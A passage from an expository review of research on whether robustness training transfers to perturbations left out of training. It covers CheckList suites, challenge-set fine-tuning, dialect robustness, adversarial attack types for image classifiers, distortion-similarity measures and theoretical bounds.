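They used the CheckList suites, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, for three tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and answering a question about a passage. Each suite consists of functionalities, or specific things to check, grouped into classes such as negation or fairness. A functionality corresponds roughly to a perturbation type and a class to a category, although many test cases are sentences written from scratch.

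Each case sets one of three expectations:

- **A fixed answer.** "The movie was not good" should count as negative.
- **No change.** The verdict on a sentence about a Christian model should stay the same if she becomes a Buddhist model.
- **A change in a given direction.** Putting "I used to think" before "this is an incredible food" should not make the model more confident in its verdict.

A functionality's pass rate is the share of its cases in which the model meets the expectation, and the suite's overall pass rate is the average of these rates.

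A model that always gives the same answer passes every test of the second kind, even if that answer is wrong. Tests of the third kind differ between tasks. For question pairs, they have a right answer. If two questions mention the same place and the test changes it in one of them, the questions no longer mean the same thing. For sentiment, they only compare the model's predictions before and after the change. Some of these are almost impossible to fail, because the model's average confidence on the suite was already 0.97 and had little room to rise.

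### From trained functionalities to new ones

Luz de Araujo and Roth trained versions of BERT, a 2018 model that is tiny by current standards, so their percentages are weak evidence about today's models. They trained one copy of each model only on ordinary data: film reviews, pairs of questions from the website Quora, or questions about Wikipedia passages. They also trained the other copies on the suite, either after the ordinary data, mixed with it from the start, or mixed with it in a second stage.

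The researchers first tested these models on new cases of the functionalities seen in training. They then repeated the training with one functionality left out at a time, then one class, then one of the three kinds of expectation. The pass rates below are calculated from the paper's aggregate scores for these tests. All figures are percentages, for standard fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

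| Task | Training | Accuracy on ordinary data | Pass rate: nothing left out | Functionality left out | Class left out | Kind of expectation left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Ordinary data only | 91.7 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| | Suite afterwards | 82.3 | 100 | 91 | 80 | 55 |
| | Mixed from the start | 91.3 | 97 | 91 | 71 | 59 |
| | Mixed in a second stage | 90.8 | 97 | 89 | 72 | 60 |
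| Question pairs | Ordinary data only | 91.3 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| | Suite afterwards | 89.4 | 98 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| | Mixed from the start | 91.9 | 96 | 68 | 60 | 64 |
| | Mixed in a second stage | 91.8 | 97 | 70 | 65 | 64 |
| Reading | Ordinary data only | 84.6 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| | Suite afterwards | 3.8 | 90 | 45 | 34 | 24 |
| | Mixed from the start | 85.5 | 98 | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| | Mixed in a second stage | 83.4 | 97 | 58 | 51 | 51 |

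The models passed nearly all the tests of functionalities they were trained on in all three suites, but their results on held-out functionalities varied widely by task. When the suite was mixed in at a second stage, the retained gain for a single left-out functionality was 78% in sentiment, 19% in question pairs and 3% in reading. When a whole class was left out, the retained gain was 31% in sentiment and 4% in question pairs, and the pass rate in reading fell below that of the model trained on ordinary data.

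The large retained gain in sentiment may come partly from the suite's format and subject matter. The film reviews are all labelled positive or negative, but the suite also has neutral sentences, which a model passes by giving both labels a similar probability. A model as confident as this one would rarely do so without training on such examples. Many of the suite's texts are tweets about airlines, which are quite unlike film reviews. Training on any part of the suite could therefore help with the rest, whichever ability the left-out part was meant to check. The study lacks a comparison model trained on ordinary airline tweets with neutral examples, which would show how much of the gain has this cause.

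The researchers also tried seven alternatives to standard fine-tuning, for a total of 24 combinations of method and training data. When a class was left out, 20 of the 24 had a significantly better aggregate score than ordinary training on the sentiment task, seven did on question pairs, and none did on reading.

When the second stage of training used only the suite, the reading model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some models trained this way answered the template questions almost perfectly but answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all. Five of the eight methods ended below 4% on ordinary questions and the other three stayed above 83%, so the drop depended on the method as well as the data.

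Some recent work still tests robustness only on the perturbations used in training. Liu and colleagues made 14 fine-tuned versions of each of six code-writing models. To isolate the effect of a single perturbation, they tested each version on the perturbation it was trained on. This test can show which perturbations training helps with, but it cannot detect the pattern in the table.

### One functionality, two verdicts

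The reading suite has a class for working out whom a word refers to, with three functionalities: personal pronouns, possessive pronouns, and "former" and "latter". When Luz de Araujo and Roth left out only possessive pronouns, most methods did better on them than ordinary training. When they left out the whole class, improvements on possessive pronouns became much rarer. Training on closely related functionalities helped, but training on the rest of the suite mostly did not. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would therefore probably reach a different conclusion about whether robustness carries over to possessive pronouns, depending on which test it was.

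Holding out more can also make the result look better. The question-pair suite has one functionality for relations that work in both directions and another for relations that don't. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" The templates are otherwise nearly identical. A model that trains on the first functionality alone can learn that swapping the names never matters, and will then fail the second. If researchers leave out both, the model can't learn this false rule from them and does better on the second. This is negative transfer between two types in the same category, where we might have expected transfer to be easiest.

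The original suite labelled the lying questions as equivalent, apparently by mistake. Luz de Araujo and Roth corrected the labels before training. With the original labels, the same false rule would have looked like successful transfer.

A sentiment model showed a response bias when its second training stage left out one whole category of tests, those with fixed answers. It labelled 95% of film reviews negative, though only 47% were. On the suite's own fixed-answer sentences, it labelled just 0.3% negative, though 43% were. It had learned to give one answer throughout the suite, which satisfies most tests that check only for consistency.

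### What the aggregate score hides

To compare models, Luz de Araujo and Roth combine the suite's pass rate s with the score i on ordinary data:

G = 2si / (s + i)

G is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low, so a model cannot score well by passing the suite and failing at everything else. The ruined reading model gets a G of 7.3 despite passing 90% of the tests it had trained for. But the same property makes G almost useless for studying transfer in that model. When a kind of expectation is left out of training, the model's pass rate drops from 90% to 24%, while G moves only from 7.3 to 6.6.

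Two models can also have nearly the same G even when most companies would clearly prefer one to the other. With a class left out, the sentiment model trained on the suite afterwards has a G of 81.0, and the one trained on mixed data in a second stage has 80.4. The first passes 80% of the held-out tests but gets 82.3% of film reviews right, while the second passes 72% and gets 90.8% right.

A method can also do well on G by changing the model very little. Linear probing, which retrains only the model's last layer, is among the methods that did not fall below the baseline in any task, according to the paper. With mixed data in a second stage, the pass rate of its sentiment model on the functionalities it had trained on rose only from 61% to 69%. With a class left out, linear probing's G was within 0.1 of the baseline in all three tasks.

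### Training on one challenge set at a time

In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction, training on one perturbation and testing on all the others. They call their approach multi-set inoculation, after an earlier technique that "inoculates" a model by fine-tuning it on a small set of difficult examples.

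The model's task is to decide whether a table of facts supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The main experiments used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model and another early relative of current systems. The five challenge sets introduce typos, negation, different numbers, different places and paraphrases. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 500 examples from each set. The results table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the model before this fine-tuning.

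| Trained on | Typos | Negation | Numbers | Places | Paraphrases | Original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | **+1.9** | −3.2 | −2.9 | −4.2 | +1.2 | +2.6 |
| Negation | −4.5 | **+25.0** | +2.4 | −0.5 | −4.7 | −5.8 |
| Numbers | −10.0 | +2.7 | **+18.2** | +12.8 | −9.5 | −10.7 |
| Places | −9.9 | +7.0 | +17.4 | **+15.9** | −13.6 | −16.9 |
| Paraphrases | +1.0 | −6.1 | +3.1 | −2.4 | **−0.3** | +0.8 |

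Scores on sets left out of training fell in 12 of 20 cases. Each set has 1,000 test items, so changes of one to three points may be noise, but the larger changes follow a pattern. Training on places raised accuracy on numbers almost as much as training on numbers did. Training on either one lowered accuracy on typos and paraphrases by about 10 points or more, and lowered accuracy on the original test by a similar amount.

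The two groups differ in whether the perturbation changes the answer. A typo or a paraphrase normally doesn't, but in the paper's examples, changing "5 years" to "10 years" or a publisher's country to a different one makes a true statement false. A model could learn to check such details against the table, or just to answer "contradicted" more often. That response bias would help with numbers and places and hurt everywhere else, much as the results table shows. Counting how often each copy gives each answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

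The model trained on places scores very well on numbers but poorly on paraphrases, so testing on a single held-out set would have been misleading, as it would have been for the held-out reasoning biases.

### The order of training

A company would normally want one model that handles every kind of perturbation, so Gupta, Pandya and colleagues also trained a single model on all five sets. In one version, they trained it on the sets one after another, trying four orders with the same number of examples from each set. In another, they shuffled all the examples together and averaged the results of five runs. In the table below, all columns except the last show accuracy in percent.

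| Order of training | Typos | Negation | Numbers | Places | Paraphrases | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 | |
| Typos, paraphrases, negation, places, numbers | 48.8 | 54.6 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.6 | +4.4 |
| Numbers, places, negation, paraphrases, typos | 58.9 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 65.3 | 68.0 | −0.6 |
| Paraphrases, typos, negation, numbers, places | 46.8 | 50.9 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 51.3 | +2.1 |
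| Places, numbers, negation, typos, paraphrases | 56.5 | 45.1 | 60.0 | 71.6 | 65.8 | −1.9 |
| All mixed | 57.0 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 65.6 | +8.5 |

Accuracy on numbers was 85.4% for the model that trained on them last and 56.1% for the model that trained on them first, though both saw equally many examples about them. The 56.1% was 11 points lower than before any of this training. The later sets had overwritten what the model had learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

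The set a model trained on last largely determined its scores. On all five sets, the model that finished with places scored within about three points of the copy trained only on places, so its four earlier rounds of training had little lasting effect. In a held-out test with sequential training, poor results on the omitted category might therefore reflect which category came last more than the omission itself.

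Mixing the sets avoided most of this. It gave a larger average gain and almost no loss on the original test (72.6% against 72.7%). The proportions mattered much less than the order. Using more examples from the sets on which the model initially did worst changed the average gain by less than a point at each matched training size.

### Sets left out of the mixture

Two further experiments left some sets out of the training mixture, so they are proper held-out-category tests. One model trained only on typos and numbers. Its accuracy on places rose by 7.5 points, which is 73% of the 10.3-point gain from training on all five sets. On negation, it kept none of the five-set model's 19-point gain. Both figures come from the same training curriculum, though the full mixture also had more examples in total.

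The other model was trained on negation, numbers and places. Its accuracy rose by 6.2 points on average over all five sets, but fell by 9.5 points on typos and 13.2 on paraphrases, the two sets left out of its training. So an average that includes trained sets can rise while robustness to every omitted set falls.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues also built a test with a new perturbation, which swaps words within a sentence ("was inside born of the US"). The model's accuracy on this test was 79% before any mixed training, 73.4% after mixed training with 100 examples from each training set, and 74.6% with 500. The researchers report that mixed training with more examples makes the model more robust to this perturbation, but these results show no sign of improvement over the original model. The test has only about 100 sentences, so the drop from 79% could be partly chance.

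The choice of baseline also matters in their work on prompts. Instead of fine-tuning GPT-3.5, they described one perturbation in the prompt and added worked examples of it. They conclude that this prepares the model for other perturbations too. Average accuracy on the five sets was 57.6% with no examples and between 61.2% and 67.1% with these prompts. But six worked examples without perturbations gave 64.2%, and only the prompt about typos beat that, so most of the apparent carry-over came from having worked examples at all.

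### Similar scores by different routes

A newer study has the control that these two lack. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, tested whether artificial perturbations prepare a model for real dialects. They continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on German, Italian and Arabic web text, with no dialect text added on purpose. One version saw the text unaltered. The others saw one of four perturbations:

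- random changes to letters;
- unusual ways of splitting words into tokens;
- random replacement of tokens;
- sound-based respellings of the kind found in dialects.

The researchers kept the perturbations at roughly equal strength and trained each version three times. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of text in the standard language and tested them on dialects in nine combinations of language and task.

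They report that training improved the dialect score in 43 of 45 comparisons, by 3.0 points on average. But nine of the 45 involve the version trained on unaltered text, which gained 2.8 points on average. Training on random letter changes raised the score by 4.3 points, while training on the other three perturbations raised it by 2.2 to 2.8, no more than unaltered text did. Most of the improvement therefore came from further training on the language.

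The extra benefit of letter changes was also concentrated in one language. Compared with clean training, it averaged 3.8 points in German, 0.7 in Italian and about zero in Arabic. In these tests the German dialects differ from the standard language largely in spelling, so random letter changes imitate them fairly closely. The Arabic dialects also differ in vocabulary and grammar, which letter changes do not imitate. The benefit seems to transfer to similar categories and to shrink as the similarity decreases.

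The versions trained on clean text, random tokens and sound-based respellings all gained between 2.7 and 2.8 points on average, but they seem to have done so in different ways. For the first two, dialect scores tended to rise more where the model had become better at predicting text (correlations of about 0.37). The version trained on sound-based respellings showed no such relationship. Its scores tended to rise more where the model had come to represent a dialect sentence and its standard equivalent more alike (a correlation of 0.70), and the same was true of the version trained on random letter changes (0.81). *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) starts from the related concern that two perturbations can change a model's output in similar ways while disrupting different internal components.

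If this is right, two models with equal scores on one held-out category may score very differently on another. A model that has learned to ignore spelling differences should handle new misspellings, but there is little reason to expect it to handle unfamiliar vocabulary. The evidence is only correlational, and judging by the published p-values, the two strong correlations are each based on about 11 dialect results. To show that more similar representations *cause* the robustness, researchers would have to change the representations directly and see whether the gain disappears, as the work on attention heads and misleading hints did by resetting the heads.

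## Image classifiers and distortions that only seem new

In the dialect study, random letter changes helped most with the dialects they resembled. Researchers can examine resemblance more precisely in images, where they can set the exact size of a perturbation and measure how similarly two perturbations affect a network. Both matter a great deal, and both are hard to judge from a perturbation's name.

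### Five types of attack at many sizes

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. In adversarial training, the classifier is attacked repeatedly as it trains and is trained to label the altered images correctly.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on photographs from 100 classes. Each copy trained against only one of five types of attack:

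- L∞ attacks can change every pixel, but none by more than a set amount.
- L2 attacks limit the overall change, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes.
- L1 attacks limit the plain sum of the changes, so they can alter a few pixels heavily.
- JPEG attacks limit the change in the form that an image takes inside JPEG compression.
- Elastic attacks move pixels around, as if someone had printed the photograph on rubber and stretched it.

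The researchers used six or seven sizes of each type, which gave 32 attacks, and tested the trained copies on all of them. The L∞, L2 and L1 attacks all adjust pixel values and differ mainly in how they limit the adjustment, so they are probably types within one category. Elastic deformation works quite differently and is closer to a separate category.

#### Why the size of the test attack matters

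The invented figures below compare an ordinary classifier with one that trained against some other attack.

| Size of the test attack | Ordinary classifier | Trained against another attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 78% | 77% | −1 |
| Medium | 30% | 55% | +25 |
| Very large | 1% | 2% | +1 |

The benefit of robustness training appeared only at the medium size of change. Very small changes barely reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy, so there was little room for improvement, and very large changes made both classifiers fail. A researcher who tested only one of these extremes would wrongly conclude that robustness does not carry over.

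Comparing two types of attack is harder still because their sizes are in different units. An elastic attack of size 4 moves pixels, while an L∞ attack of size 4 changes their brightness. The paper recommends a range of sizes for each type. At the bottom of the range, training against the attack should barely reduce accuracy. At the top, the attack should still greatly reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained against it, or should confuse people. When the researchers deliberately chose uneven ranges, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results.

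Even with well-chosen size ranges, doubling the size may make one attack much harder to withstand and another only slightly harder. The researchers therefore drew only conclusions that hold however the sizes are matched across attacks.

#### Elastic training made other attacks more effective

Training against elastic attacks of size 4 or more generally raised accuracy on elastic attacks of those sizes and lowered it on every other type of attack. This is good evidence of negative transfer, because the choice of test sizes cannot explain lower accuracy on all the other types. Classifiers trained against elastic attacks were also more accurate on those attacks than on the others, but that alone could just mean that the elastic test attacks were too weak.

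The reason for the loss is less clear. These classifiers trained only on attacked images, and strong distortion may have made them worse at recognising photographs in general. That would still be negative transfer, but it would not show that resisting elastic changes itself conflicts with resisting pixel changes.

The choice of training attack also affected how much robustness carried over. Classifiers trained against L2 attacks did slightly worse on L∞ attacks than those trained against L∞, but better on all the other types. This held at every size where L∞ training was useful. A developer who tested only on L∞ attacks would have chosen L∞ training, even though its robustness carried over less.

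### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that no training method can avoid negative transfer in one simple task, so a better method can't always prevent it.

The task is to decide whether an item belongs to class +1 or class −1. Write y for the class. Each item has one strong feature, x₀, and d weak ones, x₁ to x_d, which are random numbers with these distributions:

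x₀ ~ N(y, 1/α²)  and  x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), with η = α/√d

N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and α is a constant. If α = 2 and d = 10,000, then η = 0.02, and the sign of x₀ gives the right class 97.7% of the time. The sign of one weak feature is right only about 50.8% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all 10,000 is also right 97.7% of the time. A classifier can therefore do equally well using x₀ alone or the weak features together.

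Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04, which is enough to shift the average of each weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02. A classifier that adds up the weak features drops from 97.7% accuracy to 2.3%, while one that uses x₀ drops only to 97.3%. A classifier needs to rely on x₀ to resist small pixel changes.

Shifts and rotations have the opposite effect. If the features are arranged in a grid, like the pixels of an image, the attacker can move x₀ to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them doesn't change their sum. But a classifier that relies on x₀ can no longer read it from a fixed position. A classifier could instead ignore every position where x₀ might be and add up the other features, but then the small pixel changes would defeat it.

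Tramèr and Boneh turn this intuition into a theorem. For any classifier whatsoever,

½ (error under pixel changes + error under shifts and rotations) ≥ ½ − O(1/√N)

The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of positions, N, grows. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong half the time under both attacks, so its average error is ½. With many positions, no classifier can do much better, so a classifier can resist one attack well only by failing badly on the other. For L∞ and L1 attacks in a similar task, the lowest possible average error is exactly ½.

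Real photographs are much more complicated than this, and Tramèr and Boneh say that such proofs need not apply to them. In their experiments on real images, training against several attacks at once usually added 5% to 10% in error compared with training against each attack separately. The conflict therefore exists in practice, but it is much milder than in the theorem.

They also describe how robustness can seem to carry over when it has not. Many attacks use the classifier's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error the most. Training can make the gradient useless to the attacker without making the classifier robust, which researchers call gradient masking. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a classifier trained against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks seemed to resist all three, but attacks that did not use the gradient reduced its accuracy to 52%.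 Training against L∞ attacks alone can also mask gradients for the other two types. Higher accuracy against an attack left out of training may therefore mean only that the attack can no longer make use of the gradient.

### Measuring how close two distortions are

Ordinary distortions such as blur and snow do not have this problem, because no attacker has to search for them. Developers prepare classifiers for them by adding altered copies of images to the training set, a method called data augmentation. For a fair test on ImageNet-C, a popular benchmark with 15 distortions, they remove any augmentation that matches a test distortion.

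Mintun and colleagues found that this was not enough, since overlaid copies of shifted photographs had prepared classifiers for motion blur. To measure such similarities, they defined the Minimal Sample Distance (MSD), which they calculate in four steps:

1. Take a classifier that trained with only standard augmentation, and use the activity in its last hidden layer as a list of features, f̂(x), for each image x.
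2. For any alteration t, measure how much it changes those features on average over a fixed set of images: f(t) = E[f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)].
3. Average f(c) over many random versions of the test distortion c, to find the distortion's centre.
4. Draw many alterations a from the training augmentations, and find the one closest to that centre.

In one formula,

MSD = min over a of ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network has only two features and that the centre of motion blur is at (3, 4). An augmentation that overlays shifted copies changes the features of one image by (2, 3) and of another by (4, 3), so its average is (3, 3). The training set also includes two other augmentations.

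| Augmentation | Average change in features | Distance from motion blur |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter colours | (0, −2) | 6.7 |
| Slight rotation | (−1, 1) | 5.0 |
| Overlaid shifted copies | (3, 3) | 1.0 |

The MSD is 1.0. Removing the overlaid copies would raise it to 5.0, even though none of the three augmentations is called "blur".

An experiment by Mintun and colleagues supports using the closest augmentation rather than the average one, which in this example is 4.1 away from motion blur. They trained classifiers on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. Error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise. A few similar examples were enough, and the MSD reflects this. The distance between averages was a poor guide to error because it grew steadily as impulse noise became rarer.

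#### How well the distance predicts error

To test the measure, they trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine common image edits. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with the same 15 distortions. The table shows the rank correlation between MSD and error for each distortion. A correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the subsets by distance gives the same order as ordering them by error.

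| Category | Rank correlation between distance and error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Impulse 0.90, shot 0.83, Gaussian 0.76 |
| Blur | Motion 0.86, defocus 0.83, zoom 0.77, glass 0.69 |
| Weather | Fog 0.68, frost 0.66, snow 0.65, brightness 0.27 |
| Digital | Elastic 0.77, contrast 0.66, pixelation 0.35, JPEG 0.33 |

The correlation is above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions. But a subset with more edits is more likely to contain an edit close to a given distortion, and it is also more varied. Variety alone might make a classifier more robust.

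Another of their experiments helps separate these explanations. They drew 100,000 alterations from AugMix, a popular augmentation method, and ranked them by distance from the test distortions. They then trained classifiers on equal-sized sets of the closest, farthest or randomly chosen alterations. The farthest set lowered accuracy by about five points, and the closest raised it by about one point above ordinary AugMix. Since the sets were the same size, similarity to the test distortions itself seems to matter, although the farthest alterations may also have been less varied.

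### Testing on distortions unlike the usual ones

If augmentations help mainly with similar distortions, methods that do well on ImageNet-C should do worse on distortions unlike those in it. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new distortions and selected the ten whose average effect on the network's features was farthest from that of anything in ImageNet-C. The ten included checkerboard patterns, sparkles and the kind of distortion light produces when it passes through water.

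The most distant distortions might also have been the most severe, so the researchers chose severities at which a standard classifier made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. They also fixed their selection procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed.

The table shows error rates in percent. The three gain columns show the reduction in error compared with the standard classifier, in percentage points, calculated from the published error rates.

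| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new benchmark | Increase | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new benchmark | Same, without blue noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 | | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
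| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | +5.1 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | +4.4 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 6.7 |

Every augmentation method did worse on the new distortions. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, kept only about an eighth of its gain, while AugMix, which combines many kinds of edit, kept more than half. Five other robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new benchmark does not seem harder in general.

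The increase in error can be misleading by itself. Error rose 7.3 points for both Patch Gaussian and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, but the combination was the best method on the new benchmark by a clear margin.

Besides similarity, another reason for the decline may be that some developers tuned their methods to ImageNet-C, which they had been using to compare methods. Mintun and colleagues recommend choosing methods on one set of distortions and testing them on a dissimilar set. The validation distortions that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to its test distortions for this.

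#### How blue noise inflated the gains

One of the ten new distortions, blue noise, accounts for much of the improvement that remained. It looks conceptually similar to impulse noise, which is in ImageNet-C, but the two were far apart in the network's feature space. The researchers acknowledge that this may be a failure of their measure, and suggest it happened because impulse noise adds bright pixels while blue noise adds dark ones.

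Without blue noise, ANT's gain falls from 3.8 points to 0.6. ANT trains classifiers on noise that a second network learns to produce, so most of its gain probably came from noise training helping with noise. DeepAugment and AugMix, used separately or together, still gain 3.0 to 6.7 points, which is reasonable evidence that some robustness carries over to dissimilar distortions. But the DeepAugment results come from a single model that another team released and trained with different settings, so part of its advantage may not come from augmentation.

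### Why the names mislead, and whether the distance is a fair judge

Distortions are usually named for how a program produces them, but a classifier responds to their effect on the image. Glass blur, for example, is classed as a blur, but it swaps nearby pixels at random, so the result looks rather like noise. Training with the Patch Gaussian augmentation, which contains no blur, still helps with glass blur. Solarizing, a colour edit, resembles impulse noise because both put bright pixels into the picture. A researcher who left every kind of blur out of training but kept noise would still be training the classifier on something close to glass blur.

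If training on noise improves performance on glass blur, that is still real transfer, but it is weak evidence about performance on distortions that resemble nothing in the training set.

Measuring the distance between distortions avoids relying on their names, but the network used to measure it may not be independent of the classifiers being tested. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it had the same architecture as the classifiers whose errors it was used to predict, and it was trained on the same photographs. If two distortions have nearly the same effect on its features, a similar network will probably learn to handle both together. The distance may therefore partly measure how similarly such a network responds to two distortions, rather than how similar they are independently of the network.

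Architecture does not seem to matter much. Mintun and colleagues repeated the analysis with features from VGG, an older design, and the correlations followed the same pattern but were mostly a little lower, such as 0.81 instead of 0.86 for motion blur. But VGG was also trained on CIFAR-10, so its features could miss the same differences between distortions. The measure also works poorly for brightness, where the correlation was 0.27 with the original features and 0.08 with VGG. Researchers can use a distance like this to identify a category that is too close to the training set to hold out, but a large distance does not prove that a category is new.

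### What theory can promise about unforeseen attacks

All these tests cover perturbations that a researcher has thought of. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) ask what we can know about an attack that nobody has tried. They call an attack unforeseen if the attacker can make every change in testing that was available in training, and more.

Write L_S for a classifier's average loss when the attacker picks the worst change in S for each image, and L_T for the same with T. The second cannot be smaller, because the attacker has more options. To limit the difference, Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a part h that turns an image into features and a part g that turns features into an answer. They then define variation as

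V(h, T) = E[ max ‖ h(x₁) − h(x₂) ‖ ]

where x₁ and x₂ are any two versions of an image that the attacker can produce with T. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The worst version under T and the worst version under S are both available under T, so the distance between their features is no more than the maximum in the formula.
2. If g magnifies differences in its input by at most a factor of σ, the answers differ by at most σ times that distance.
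3. If the loss changes by at most ρ for each unit of change in the answer, the losses differ by at most ρσ times that distance.

Averaging over images gives

L_T − L_S ≤ ρσ V(h, T)

With invented values of ρ = 1, σ = 2 and V = 0.1, the loss under the unforeseen attack could exceed the loss under the attack used in training by at most 0.2.

Developers cannot calculate V(h, T) without knowing T, but they can calculate V(h, S), so they need a rule that bounds V(h, T) in terms of V(h, S). Dai and colleagues call such a rule an expansion function and prove that one exists for linear features and the pixel attacks described above. There is generally no such rule for a classifier trained only on clean images, because S then contains only the original image and V(h, S) is always zero, however much the features change under attack.

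It is unclear whether neural networks have an expansion function. The researchers measured variation in 315 saved versions of their classifiers for each training attack, and a straight line through zero could bound the results in every case they tried. The slope was 1.00 from L∞ attacks to a combination of L∞ and L2 attacks, but 16.12 from L2 attacks to the same combination, and a slope that steep gives a very weak guarantee. The researchers warn that their bounds can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

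The theorem limits the gap between two losses for one classifier, so it has the same weakness as the robustness gap. A classifier whose features never change has no variation and no gap, but it is useless. The theorem also does not compare the classifier with a reference model, so it cannot establish transfer.

#### Training for low variation

The theorem does suggest adding a training penalty for variation under the known attack. The table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. In every test listed after the trained attack, the attacker could use either that attack or the new one.

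| Trained attack and method | Clean images | Trained attack | Larger L2 attack | Spatial distortion | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, no penalty | 88.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 66.5 |
| L2, with penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 67.3 |
| L∞, no penalty | 82.8 | 47.5 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 47.5 |
| L∞, with penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 48.8 |

As with the consistency penalty for tool-using agents, the methods nearly tie on the trained perturbation and differ on some of the new ones. The penalty raised the L2 classifier's accuracy under spatial distortion from 0.8% to 34.4%, a gain far too large to come from the 0.7-point improvement on the trained attack. Clean accuracy fell by 3.3 points for the L2 classifier and almost 10 for the L∞ one.

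The table also shows that an attack's severity can make results misleading. For the L2 classifier without the penalty, doubling the size of the trained attack cut accuracy from 66.7% to 34.7%, while adding the option of recolouring hardly changed it. The recolouring attack may have been too weak at this setting to add anything, so testing only recolouring could make L2 robustness seem to carry over almost perfectly to a new type of attack.

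### Larger comparisons since 2025

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares many more classifiers. It combines 40 pretrained networks, two training losses, three ways of fine-tuning and six collections of photographs, giving 1,440 classifiers. It trains all of them against L∞ attacks and tests each on five kinds of input, for 7,200 measurements in total.

The paper describes all five as unseen in training, but one is clean images and another is L∞ attacks of the same size as in training. That leaves L1 attacks, L2 attacks and a group of 11 common distortions, or 4,320 measurements. The common distortions include changes in brightness and contrast, which training already varied at random. Every classifier was trained with attacks, so the study can show which choices correlate with better scores on perturbations left out of training, but not how much adversarial training helped.

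Classifiers that did well on one kind of input usually did well on the others. After full fine-tuning, the average correlation between their rankings on different kinds of input was about 0.80. It was 0.85 among the largest networks and 0.61 among the smallest, so a conclusion drawn from large networks may not hold for small ones. The correlations could arise because robustness carried over or because some networks were simply better at recognising images. The average also ignores the sign of each correlation, so a perfect reversal of the ranking would count as perfect consistency.

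One of the two losses, TRADES, penalises a classifier for giving different predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image. It had a higher overall score than ordinary adversarial training, which fits the results for the other consistency penalties. However, that score includes accuracy on clean images, which TRADES trains directly and ordinary adversarial training does not, so some of its advantage may come from better clean accuracy.

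#### A map of which attacks help or harm each other

In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied 21 attacks, including fog, blur, JPEG changes and the three pixel attacks. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier already trained against L∞ attacks, fine-tuned it briefly against individual attacks, and recorded how its accuracy on the others changed.

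Training against pixel attacks improved robustness to most of the other attacks, such as fog and blur, but training against most of those made the classifier less robust to pixel attacks. A single transfer score for each pair of attacks, like the averaged score Laugros and colleagues use for pairs of distortions, would hide this difference.

The starting point may explain part of the asymmetry. The classifier already had a good deal of L∞ robustness, and fine-tuning on any other attack could have reduced that robustness. It had less to lose against most other attacks because it was less robust to them at the start. Wang and colleagues also describe the fine-tuning as sequential, and if each round started from the previous result, the order would matter too. Starting every round from a classifier with no adversarial training would show how much of the pattern comes from the attacks themselves.

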